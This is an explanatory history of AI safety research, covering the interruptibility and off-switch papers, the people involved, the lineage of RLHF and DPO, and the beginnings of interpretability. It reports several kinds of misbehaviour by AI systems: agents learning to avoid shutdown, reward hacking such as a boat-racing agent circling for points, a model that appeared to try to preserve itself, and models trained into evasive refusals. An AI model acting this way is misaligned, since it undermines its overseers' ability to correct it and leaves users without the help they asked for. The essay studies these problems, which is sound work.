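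*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long report led by Google DeepMind, still used the cleaning robot example to introduce AI accidents. The report also noted that a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had widened the subject to include monitoring and effects on society as a whole.

### Learning to avoid the stop button

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, another 2016 paper, by Orseau and Armstrong, studied what a robot learns from being stopped. Their robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, outdoor work is worth about 0.5 points on average, so it learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have it outside.

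Orseau and Armstrong's solution was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in the world. Whether this works depends on the learning method. Suppose the robot is outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning, a common method, bases the value of the situation on the best action available, so the value is 1 even if somebody forces the robot to stop. Sarsa, another common method, uses the action the robot actually takes, so the value is 0 after a forced stop. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible, and Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change makes Sarsa safe too.

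The proof for these methods assumes that the robot can reach every situation and will try every action there infinitely often. Interruptions must also be unreliable at first, or the robot may never explore enough to learn its task. Orseau and Armstrong proved a similar result for an idealised agent that no computer could run, and presented it as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The result covers only part of that fear, because an agent that acts as if nobody will ever stop it has no reason to disable the button but also none to keep it working. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, therefore classed the problem as one part of corrigibility.

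*Safely Interruptible Agents* came from DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. Laurent Orseau worked at DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong listed the other two as his affiliations. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that Oxford academics were teaming up with DeepMind, while MIRI introduced Armstrong as one of its research associates in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). The method built on the 2015 corrigibility paper by MIRI and Armstrong. Within about a year, a question that MIRI had helped formulate had become a joint project with DeepMind, a Google company.

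### A machine that is unsure what people want

At Berkeley, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wanted to build machines that are uncertain about their objective. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell (2016) formulated the idea mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which opens with Wiener's 1960 warning that we should be sure the purpose put into the machine is the one we really want.

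Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward a person is pursuing from what they do. Russell and Andrew Ng published an early method in 2000. A robot shouldn't adopt the inferred reward as its own, because after watching people make coffee every morning it would try to get coffee for itself. It may also learn little from a person who makes coffee efficiently but doesn't show it where the spare supplies are.

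The Berkeley group therefore described a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. Both can earn more if the robot learns the goal, so the human has a reason to teach it.

In one of their examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 points to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 points. But the robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 points, but the robot can infer that she values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

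In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers asked when such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. By the time of this paper, Abbeel listed both OpenAI and Berkeley as his employers.

Suppose it is tidying a desk and considers throwing out a pile of papers. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 points to the owner. Otherwise they matter to her and the loss is 20 points. (These numbers are invented.)

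| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (70%) | Papers matter (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them out at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is best because the owner will switch the robot off only if the papers matter. The robot wants what is good for her, so it treats her decision as useful information. Waiting gains it 6 points over its next best choice. In general, if the human always decides correctly, the gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit from cases where the action is good (0.7 × 10 = 7) and the expected harm from cases where it is bad (0.3 × 20 = 6).

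If the robot is certain that the papers are rubbish, the second amount is zero and it gains nothing by waiting. It should then bypass the owner if there is any chance, in its view, that she will stop it by mistake. Less extreme confidence causes a similar problem. If she makes the wrong decision a fixed share of the time, the robot in the table should wait as long as that share is below about 46%. A robot that is 99% sure the papers are rubbish should wait only if the share is below about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that deference is sometimes wrong. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

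The game explains why uncertainty helps, but it doesn't show how to keep a machine suitably uncertain as it learns. A robot that is confident but mistaken is the most dangerous kind, and it has the least reason to wait. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) confirmed with real machine learning models that a machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Two of the three worked at IDSIA, the Lugano institute where Legg had written his thesis.

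*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and others, argued that the original game's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes were usually unrealistic, and gave a rule that covers any pattern of beliefs and mistakes. The paper grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme.

Computation was another obstacle, because the number of options a solver had to consider grew exponentially with the number of goals the human might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor and the need to assume a perfectly rational human. The problems it solved were larger than earlier ones but still tiny compared with anything a language model does.

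### From Canberra, Harvard and Berkeley

Hutter, who had supervised Legg in Lugano, later moved to the Australian National University in Canberra, and two of his students there followed Legg to DeepMind. One of them, Jan Leike, became interested in AI safety in about 2012, mostly by reading online, while he was a master's student working on software verification. He said in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) that he chose to study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, because nobody then knew what kind of system would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work people can.

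Leike's 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, includes a proof that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice in its definition. He also worked with MIRI on how such agents could reason about one another. His next move is visible in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, which lists him at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute but gives a Google email address for him.

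Everitt studied mathematics, philosophy and computer science at Stockholm before his doctorate in Canberra. He wrote *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a survey of the field, with Hutter and Gary Lea. By 2023 he was leading a group of researchers at DeepMind, according to Stockholm University's *He became an AI researcher*.

Victoria Krakovna's interest in AI safety, like Leike's, came from outside her university department. Her 2016 Harvard dissertation, listed by Harvard DASH, was about machine learning models that people can interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she says she became convinced that AI safety was important through the rationality community, the circle around forums such as LessWrong. She co-founded the Future of Life Institute while still a student and joined DeepMind's safety team after her PhD.

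Rohin Shah began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2014, working on programs that write other programs. He moved to CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. In his dissertation, he proposed that a machine could learn about people's preferences from the state they have left the world in. For instance, an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been taking care not to knock it over. He had joined DeepMind by January 2021, when CHAI announced the dissertation in *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021).

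Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who had worked on both of the 2016 game papers, joined later, in a more senior role. FAR.AI's profile *Anca Dragan* lists her as both DeepMind's director of AI safety and alignment and an associate professor at Berkeley.

Christiano went from Berkeley to OpenAI in 2017 and worked there on learning from human feedback. Leike joined OpenAI in 2021 and in 2024 moved to Anthropic, where several established academics were already working on alignment. Samuel Bowman, a New York University professor who had helped create GLUE, a widely used test of language understanding, went there on leave in 2022. Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, both professors at Toronto, also joined Anthropic's alignment work. Ethan Perez came straight from a doctorate at New York University under Kyunghyun Cho, who co-wrote the 2014 attention paper.

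CHAI's alumni have gone to universities and independent safety organisations as well as companies. CHAI's *Our People* lists 22 former members. Five work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, five became professors and five work at independent safety organisations. The rest include one person at Google outside DeepMind and one at Meta. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of both game papers, became a professor at MIT. The list omits Erik Jenner, a student of Russell who joined DeepMind's safety team in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*.

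### From proofs to experiments

Leike said he left theory because neural networks had started to work. DeepMind's Atari program and AlphaGo, which beat a world-class Go player in 2016, persuaded him that deep reinforcement learning was promising, but his mathematical tools did not fit it. Proofs that reinforcement learning will succeed mostly concern small problems in which a computer can store a separate value for every situation. When a program has to estimate values for situations it has never seen, as a neural network does, the guarantees can fail even in examples with only two situations. Leike concluded that he could either spend years looking for better theory, as many able people had done, or experiment on systems that already existed.

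In 2017 Leike, Krakovna, Everitt, Orseau, Legg and three DeepMind colleagues built a set of small grid-based games for such experiments. Several tested problems from the 2016 papers, including side effects and interruption. In some of the games, the agent sees one score while the researchers keep a hidden score that measures what they actually want. An agent that takes the shortest route may get the highest visible score but lose hidden points for damage it causes along the way. Two of the leading learning methods of the time did poorly on the hidden scores. The designers thought that judging an agent on a score it cannot see was a realistic picture of a badly specified reward, though one could object that it is unfair.

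Reward hacking also occurred in larger systems. An OpenAI agent learning a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, so instead of finishing the race, it circled in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. Omohundro could only argue that a machine might do this, but researchers could now change the reward and rerun the game.

Formal theory became less prominent but did not disappear. In 2019, one team in DeepMind's technical AGI safety group worked on the theory of agents' incentives, another analysed existing agents, and Leike's worked on learning rewards from people. Outside the companies, MIRI stopped supporting its research on the foundations of agency in 2024 and concentrated on public campaigning.

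The companies were only partly responsible for this change. Amodei and colleagues had already called for experiments when two of them were still students, and Leike's reasons were mainly technical. But he gave those reasons as a DeepMind employee, and the company naturally hired people who wanted to work on the kind of system it was building.

### Did the companies narrow the agenda?

Some of the criticism comes from inside the companies. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to new products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, suggest that most other technical safety researchers, especially those at AI companies, do not build the technical tools that governance needs, such as measurements that apply across companies. They also see their own DeepMind team as more focused than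 those at Anthropic and OpenAI on AI much more capable than today's. They were advertising that team, so they had a reason to stress its differences from rival teams, but they also admitted that their focus on the future had probably made them late to useful work on current models.

The subject had narrowed in another way before the companies had large safety teams. Amodei and colleagues supported research on privacy, fairness, deliberate misuse and economic effects, but left these topics off their list of accidents. This made the list easier to test, but it also made it easier to treat safety as engineering, with less attention to who owns a system and who decides how to use it.

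The usual reply is that safety researchers need to be where the most capable models are. Leike argued in 2019 that they should belong to the project that builds AGI, because he did not think anyone could add safety at a late stage. Farquhar and Shah point to their access to frontier models, to information about how the company trained them, and to computing power. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes how their colleagues used this access to investigate a modern version of the off-switch problem, in which a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself. The team found that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. They could not have determined from Omohundro's argument alone whether this model had a drive to survive.

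People still disagree about whether such results are good evidence about far more capable systems. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Shah said he expected to see problems coming, because researchers can already work on interpretability and on supervising systems that outperform people. Wiblin, the interviewer, pressed him on this optimism, and the two discussed why success with current models is only weak evidence about superhuman ones. The case for access is strongest for research that needs a model's weights or training history, and weaker for theory. Farquhar and Shah say that many of their own ideas gain little from being pursued inside a frontier lab. Their team has advised more than 70 outside projects in two years.

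### The safety teams in 2026

Shah now leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the company's main group working on technical ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Sebastian Farquhar, who writes the team's public updates with him, keeps a research fellowship in an Oxford machine learning group, according to MATS's *Sebastian Farquhar*. Krakovna is still on the team. Her work has shifted from side effects to whether models might deceive the people supervising them, according to MATS's *Victoria Krakovna*. One of her current methods is the honeypot, a test that gives a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave and records what it does.

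The team's work has moved closer to Google's products. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities because working on them took a lot of effort and seemed to teach little about future dangers. By 2026 the team thought lessons from current models would probably carry over to the systems that might soon speed up AI research, because the two seemed similar enough. It now works with the Gemini teams on training, and with Google's security staff on software that monitors AI agents inside the company.

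Some of the 2016 agenda is still recognisable. A method called MONA is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step reward hacks, even those a human supervisor would not notice. For scalable oversight, the team studies debates in which AI systems criticise each other's arguments so that a weaker judge can assess them. The team also still does some formal theory, including a proof that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of tasks must have learned a model of its world.

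The CHAI graduate Sam Toyer works on model safety at OpenAI. Christiano left the company in 2021 and later led safety at the US government's main AI agency. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to 80,000 Hours.

DeepMind's July 2026 hiring notice does not require every applicant to be an experienced researcher. Some roles depend more on engineering, and candidates may use AI coding agents in the engineering interviews. But Farquhar and Shah ask applicants why they want the job, and they look for people who believe AGI could arrive soon and threaten human survival.

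## Where did learning from human feedback come from?

The main ideas behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came from statisticians and robotics researchers. Most of them worked at universities, and few worked on AI safety. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind combined these ideas with deep neural networks. OpenAI then applied the method to language models, and by the end of 2022 RLHF had helped turn them into usable chatbots.

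### A formula for comparing two things

People often find it easier to compare two things than to score them. Someone tasting two wines can usually say which is better, but may struggle to score each out of 100 and use the same scale a week later. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out how to turn such comparisons into measurements. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, of Virginia Polytechnic Institute, published the version that most RLHF systems use.

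The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a strength, p, which is a positive number. The probability that a person prefers item i to item j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A wine of strength 3 should therefore beat a wine of strength 1 three times out of four. Nobody knows the strengths in advance, so statisticians collect many comparisons and estimate the strengths that best fit them. They can then predict how people would choose between two wines that nobody has compared directly.

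It is often more convenient to give each item a score, r, where p = e^r. Scores can be negative, and only the difference between them affects the prediction, so adding 5 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Chess players' Elo ratings work the same way, and a difference of 1 in r corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published essentially the same model in 1929 to rank players in chess tournaments.

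### Learning rewards from people

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell were both at Berkeley when they published their work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, in 2000. One difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. If every action had zero reward, for example, any behaviour would be optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that made the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives.

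Later versions describe each situation by a list of features, such as a car's speed and whether it has hit a pedestrian, and learn how much each feature matters. The program starts with a guess, finds the best way to drive according to that guess, and compares the result with an expert's driving. If its driving scores higher than the expert's under that guess, the guess must be wrong, so the program adjusts it and tries again. This works only if an expert can demonstrate the task, which no one can do for a six-legged robot learning to run.

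In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced TAMER, a system that removed the need for a demonstration. A person watches a program play a game such as Tetris and signals approval or disapproval of its moves. TAMER learns to predict these signals and picks the move with the highest predicted approval. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) counts TAMER among the first methods that resemble modern RLHF.

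In 2011, a University of Alberta group that included Richard Sutton used similar feedback to train the controller of a prosthetic arm. The controller learned only while a person was giving feedback, so this method would be impractical for a video game that takes a program thousands of hours to master.

### Ranking robots in Paris and Oregon

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked in a laboratory that Université Paris-Sud shared with two French public research bodies, CNRS and INRIA. They were interested in swarms of robots. An expert can often tell whether a swarm is behaving well without knowing what each robot should do. Without that knowledge, the expert can't write a reward or give a demonstration. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) therefore asked the expert only to compare behaviours. They tested the method on one robot in a maze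 and two interacting robots.

*APRIL* (2012) refined an earlier method by the same researchers. A robot demonstrates a behaviour, and an expert ranks it against the best one so far. The robot then updates its model of the expert's preferences and uses the model to choose what to demonstrate next.

The software sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into a set of typical states and recorded the share of time the robot spent in each. The model simply multiplied each share by a learned weight and added the results. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot spends 60% of its time moving freely, 30% against a wall and 10% spinning on the spot, and the weights for these states are 1, −0.5 and −1. The behaviour then scores 0.6 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.35.

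To save the expert's time, APRIL kept track of every set of weights consistent with the rankings so far and chose the demonstrations with the largest expected improvement across them. It learned a competent policy from a couple of dozen rankings in two simulations, one of driving an underpowered car up a hill and one of cancer treatment.

At the Athens conference where Akrour and colleagues presented their first version, a group from Marburg and Darmstadt presented *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), which also combined preference learning with reinforcement learning. Their program ranked possible actions by simulating the results of each, so it did not need human feedback.

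A year later, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli at Oregon State University argued in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* that the Paris method demanded too much of the expert, who had to judge long demonstrations. They instead had the expert compare pairs of short snippets that began from the same situation. In a bicycle simulation, each snippet lasted only a few seconds. The program kept a range of guesses about the expert's ideal behaviour, and one of its strategies was to ask about situations where two of these guesses led to clearly different actions.

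The "expert" in the Oregon experiments was a program with a built-in target and some random error. The experiments therefore showed that short comparisons contain enough information to learn from, but not that people could supply it reliably.

### The 2017 experiment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was motivated by AI safety. It cited Bostrom, Russell and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for the worry that a system may maximise its reward without doing what people want. Of the six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. Tom Brown listed no employer.

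Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. An agent acts in a simulated world, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and the agent starts using its updated predictions.

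The reward model is a neural network that gives a number to each moment of a clip. The software adds these up and uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict which clip the person will prefer. If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability that the person picks the first clip is

P = e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73.

Training then compares the prediction with the person's answer. If the person picks the first clip, the prediction was nearly right and the reward model changes only a little. If the person picks the second, the correction to the gap between the two totals is nearly three times as large.

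The formula underestimates how often people make mistakes when the totals are far apart. With a gap of 10, it puts the chance that the person picks the worse clip at about 1 in 22,000, but people make careless mistakes far more often. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, with each clip equally likely to be picked. For totals of 2 and 1, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71. The prediction cannot exceed 0.95 however large the gap, so a single mistaken answer distorts the reward model less.

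| Task | Comparisons | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Mostly contractors | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Substantial learning on most games, but uneven |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | The researchers | The robot flipped, landed upright and repeated |

The backflip was the most striking result because nobody knew how to write a reward for it. The researchers taught it by comparing clips for less than an hour.

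In the Atari experiments, human feedback helped in some games but not in others. In Q\*bert, the agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score. An agent that moves at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it scores almost nothing, but the contractors gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

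People also had to give feedback throughout training. When the team used only comparisons made at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The agent was maximising a reward model that had captured only part of the goal.

### What was new in 2017

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as the 2012 paper by Akrour and colleagues and a 2014 successor, and that their way of collecting feedback closely followed Wilson's. They treated TAMER as less closely related and mentioned that their set-up could count as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the Berkeley group's game between a human and a robot. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey that Stone co-wrote, also describes the 2017 work as an extension of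 earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning.

The main novelty was using deep networks for both the agent and the reward model. The Paris group could describe a behaviour with a short list of weighted features because its problems had at most four degrees of freedom. The robots of 2017 had dozens, and nobody supplied features for the Atari games. The agent's reward also kept changing as the reward model learned, which ruled out some learning algorithms. For the robots, the team used TRPO, the method John Schulman had developed at Berkeley.

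The 2017 team used short clips, as Wilson and colleagues had in Oregon, rather than the whole demonstrations that experts ranked in the Paris work. The team contributed evidence that real people could judge such clips quickly and well enough, even if they knew nothing about the algorithm. It collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, with less than ten times as much human time.

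### From video clips to summaries

OpenAI first applied the method to language models in 2019, in work led by Daniel Ziegler. The model learned to summarise articles mostly by copying sentences from them, because the people judging it liked copied sentences better than the researchers did. Florian Böhm and colleagues, several of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, used much the same idea that year. They learned a reward from 2,500 human ratings of news summaries and trained a summariser with it.

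In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues named both projects as their closest predecessors. The team, all at OpenAI, wanted a model that could summarise Reddit posts. Developers had usually trained such models to imitate summaries written by people, but imitation does not distinguish well between serious errors, such as an invented fact, and trivial ones, such as an unexpected synonym. The team instead collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them and used PPO to train the summariser.

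People compared each model's summary of a post with the one the post's author had written. They preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time after it was trained on human feedback, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. Part of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. After an adjustment for length, people still preferred the summaries of the largest feedback model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time.

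A model that pursues a learned reward may drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

total reward = r − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability).

If training doubles an answer's probability, the penalty is β × ln 2, or about 0.69β, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Stiennon and colleagues took this penalty from research on dialogue by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stiennon's team traced the reward model to "learning to rank", a field in which researchers had long trained search engines on users' clicks.

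### InstructGPT

Lambert points out that a model that has only learned to predict the next word may follow a question about the capital of France with another about the capital of Germany. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They were on OpenAI's alignment team, and Christiano and Leike were again co-authors.

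The team hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This used about 33,000 prompts.
3. PPO trained the model to earn a high score from the reward model on about 31,000 customer prompts.

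Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 was given some worked examples in the prompt. In tasks where the answer should rely only on a text supplied by the user, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

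InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias, and it scored somewhat lower on standard language tests until the team mixed ordinary next-word training back in. Most of the judges were contractors who had also supplied the training data. A separate group that had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with a particular group of people, not with human values in general.

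OpenAI trained ChatGPT in the same way later that year, with small changes to how it collected the data. A technique that safety researchers had developed to stop machines pursuing the wrong goal was now part of a mass-market product. Safety and usefulness overlap here, since a user who wants a useful answer also wants the system to do what they meant.

### AI feedback at Anthropic

Amodei and Brown, who had worked on the 2017 paper, were by then at Anthropic and had run into two problems with human feedback. Their contractors rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the model learned to evade them and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. It was also hard to tell what values the feedback had instilled in the model, because nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and summarise their combined effect.

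In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judgements of harm with about ten written principles. In the first stage, they gave a model trained only to be helpful a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. After it answered, they asked it to criticise its answer against one of the principles and rewrite it. The rewritten wifi answer explained that getting in would invade the neighbour's privacy. The team then trained a model on many such revisions.

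The second stage follows RLHF closely, except that an AI system makes some of the comparisons that people made in 2017. The model produces two answers to each harmful prompt, and the AI system picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model is trained on these choices and on human judgements about helpfulness, and it then provides the reward for reinforcement learning.

Contractors judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human judgements of harm. But Anthropic had told the contractors to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured a method designed to reduce evasion. People still had to choose the principles, and Bai and colleagues admitted choosing them in a fairly ad hoc way.

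### Stanford removes a step

RLHF is awkward to run because it needs a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning stage that can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to avoid both in *Direct Preference Optimization*. All six authors were at Stanford. Chelsea Finn, one of the senior authors, had earlier co-written a paper on inverse reinforcement learning at Berkeley with Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel. Christiano and colleagues cited that paper.

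Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the same goal as OpenAI's method, to maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Mathematicians already knew the best solution, which is to multiply each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescale the results so they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with probability 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by e raised to the reward gives 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Rescaled to sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27.

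Rafailov and colleagues ran this calculation backwards. Given the new and original probabilities, anyone can recover the difference between the rewards:

ln(0.73 / 0.5) − ln(0.27 / 0.5) = 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1.

The rescaling step doesn't affect this difference because it is the same for both answers. A real model has so many possible answers that the rescaling factor is impractical to compute, so the method is practical only because the factor cancels out. Since the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference, the language model's own probabilities can replace a reward model.

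Training then adjusts the language model until these implied rewards predict people's choices. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger correction when the model ranks them in the wrong order. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and was at least as good at summaries and short dialogues.

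According to Lambert, no influential model used DPO until late 2023, when developers found that it needed smaller training steps than they had been using. Hugging Face's Zephyr and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2, both of which Lambert worked on, then made it popular among developers of open models. The following year, Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO, which university researchers had developed to simplify a company's technique.

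### Preference training in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert's September 2026 edition divides the later training of language models into imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training mainly shapes tone, format and other qualities that are hard to specify. Most recent innovation has been in training on checkable answers, which uses a growing share of the computation.

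Developers have also started to train several specialist models and then teach one final model to reproduce their skills. Moonshot used nine specialists for Kimi K3, and DeepSeek used more than ten for DeepSeek V4. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning, but Lambert finds that reinforcement learning still gives better results. The leading companies do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Claude's or ChatGPT's behaviour still comes from human comparisons.

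The Bradley-Terry formula from 1952 is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses it to set out reward modelling and DPO. *RENEW* (2026) applies it to a new purpose, using people's comparisons to improve a program's learned simulation of the world instead of its goals.

The formula's main weakness is that it assumes every answer has a single score. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. It cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although this can easily happen when the members disagree. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites this limitation as a reason to treat preference learning as a game, which does not require a single score.

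### How much credit does each stage deserve?

The Paris group deserves the most credit for the basic idea. By 2012 Akrour and colleagues had a machine that showed a person its behaviour, learned a model of that person's preferences from comparisons, and used the model to improve. The Oregon group contributed the use of short clips. Neither group worked with language or was trying to make powerful AI safe.

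Bradley and Terry's contribution is easy to document, but their formula was probably replaceable, since Wilson and colleagues used one based on the bell curve, closer to Thurstone's, for the same purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning and TAMER helped establish that a machine could learn its reward from people, but the 2017 algorithm could have looked much the same without either.

The case for crediting the companies with the 2017 step is stronger than the word "scaling" suggests, because nobody had shown that a few hours of human judgement could guide a deep network. A university group could have afforded the work, since Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. But OpenAI and DeepMind had brought together people who were good at deep reinforcement learning and also worried about badly specified goals. Several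 of them had only recently left universities.

InstructGPT relied on two things no university had, a model like GPT-3 and a supply of prompts from paying customers. The algorithm had changed little since the summarisation work, and Ouyang and colleagues described their method as a direct application of RLHF. But they showed that it worked on the wide range of things people ask for. This was the most important step in making chatbots useful, and OpenAI deserves most of the credit for it. Anthropic's AI feedback and Stanford's DPO made preference training cheaper or simpler after others had shown that it worked.

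The academic part of the lineage is easy to miss in the later papers. Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to the 2017 paper and a follow-up on Atari games, both by company researchers. Readers have to go to the 2017 paper to find citations of the work in Paris and Oregon.

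## Where did research on the inside of neural networks come from?

Interpretability's central formula came from vision science, and university computer scientists made the first pictures of what network units respond to. Since about 2015, companies and independent researchers have led much of the work. Chris Olah, who never earned a degree, is probably the field's most influential figure.

### Sparse coding

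Many cells in the first visual area of a mammal's brain each respond to an edge at a particular position and angle. Bruno Olshausen and David Field, in Cornell University's psychology department, suspected that these responses were an efficient way to describe natural scenes. They proposed a sparse code, which has a large set of patterns available but uses only a few for any one image.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested this with a program that rebuilds small pieces of photographs by adding patterns together in different amounts. The program adjusts the patterns and the amounts to minimise

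cost = squared reconstruction error + λ × Σ S(a_i),

where a_i is the amount of pattern i and λ sets how much sparseness matters. The function S makes it expensive to spread the work over many patterns. One of the three versions they tried was simply the absolute value of a. One pattern at strength 1 then costs 1, while two patterns at strength 0.71, with about the same sum of squares, cost 1.42.

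Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel pieces of ten landscape photographs. The formula has no term for edges, but most of the patterns became short edges at particular positions, angles and scales, much like those the brain cells respond to. When they built artificial images from known patterns, the program recovered those patterns. It did not explain why some cells respond only to movement in one direction. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions, which later became the important case for language models.

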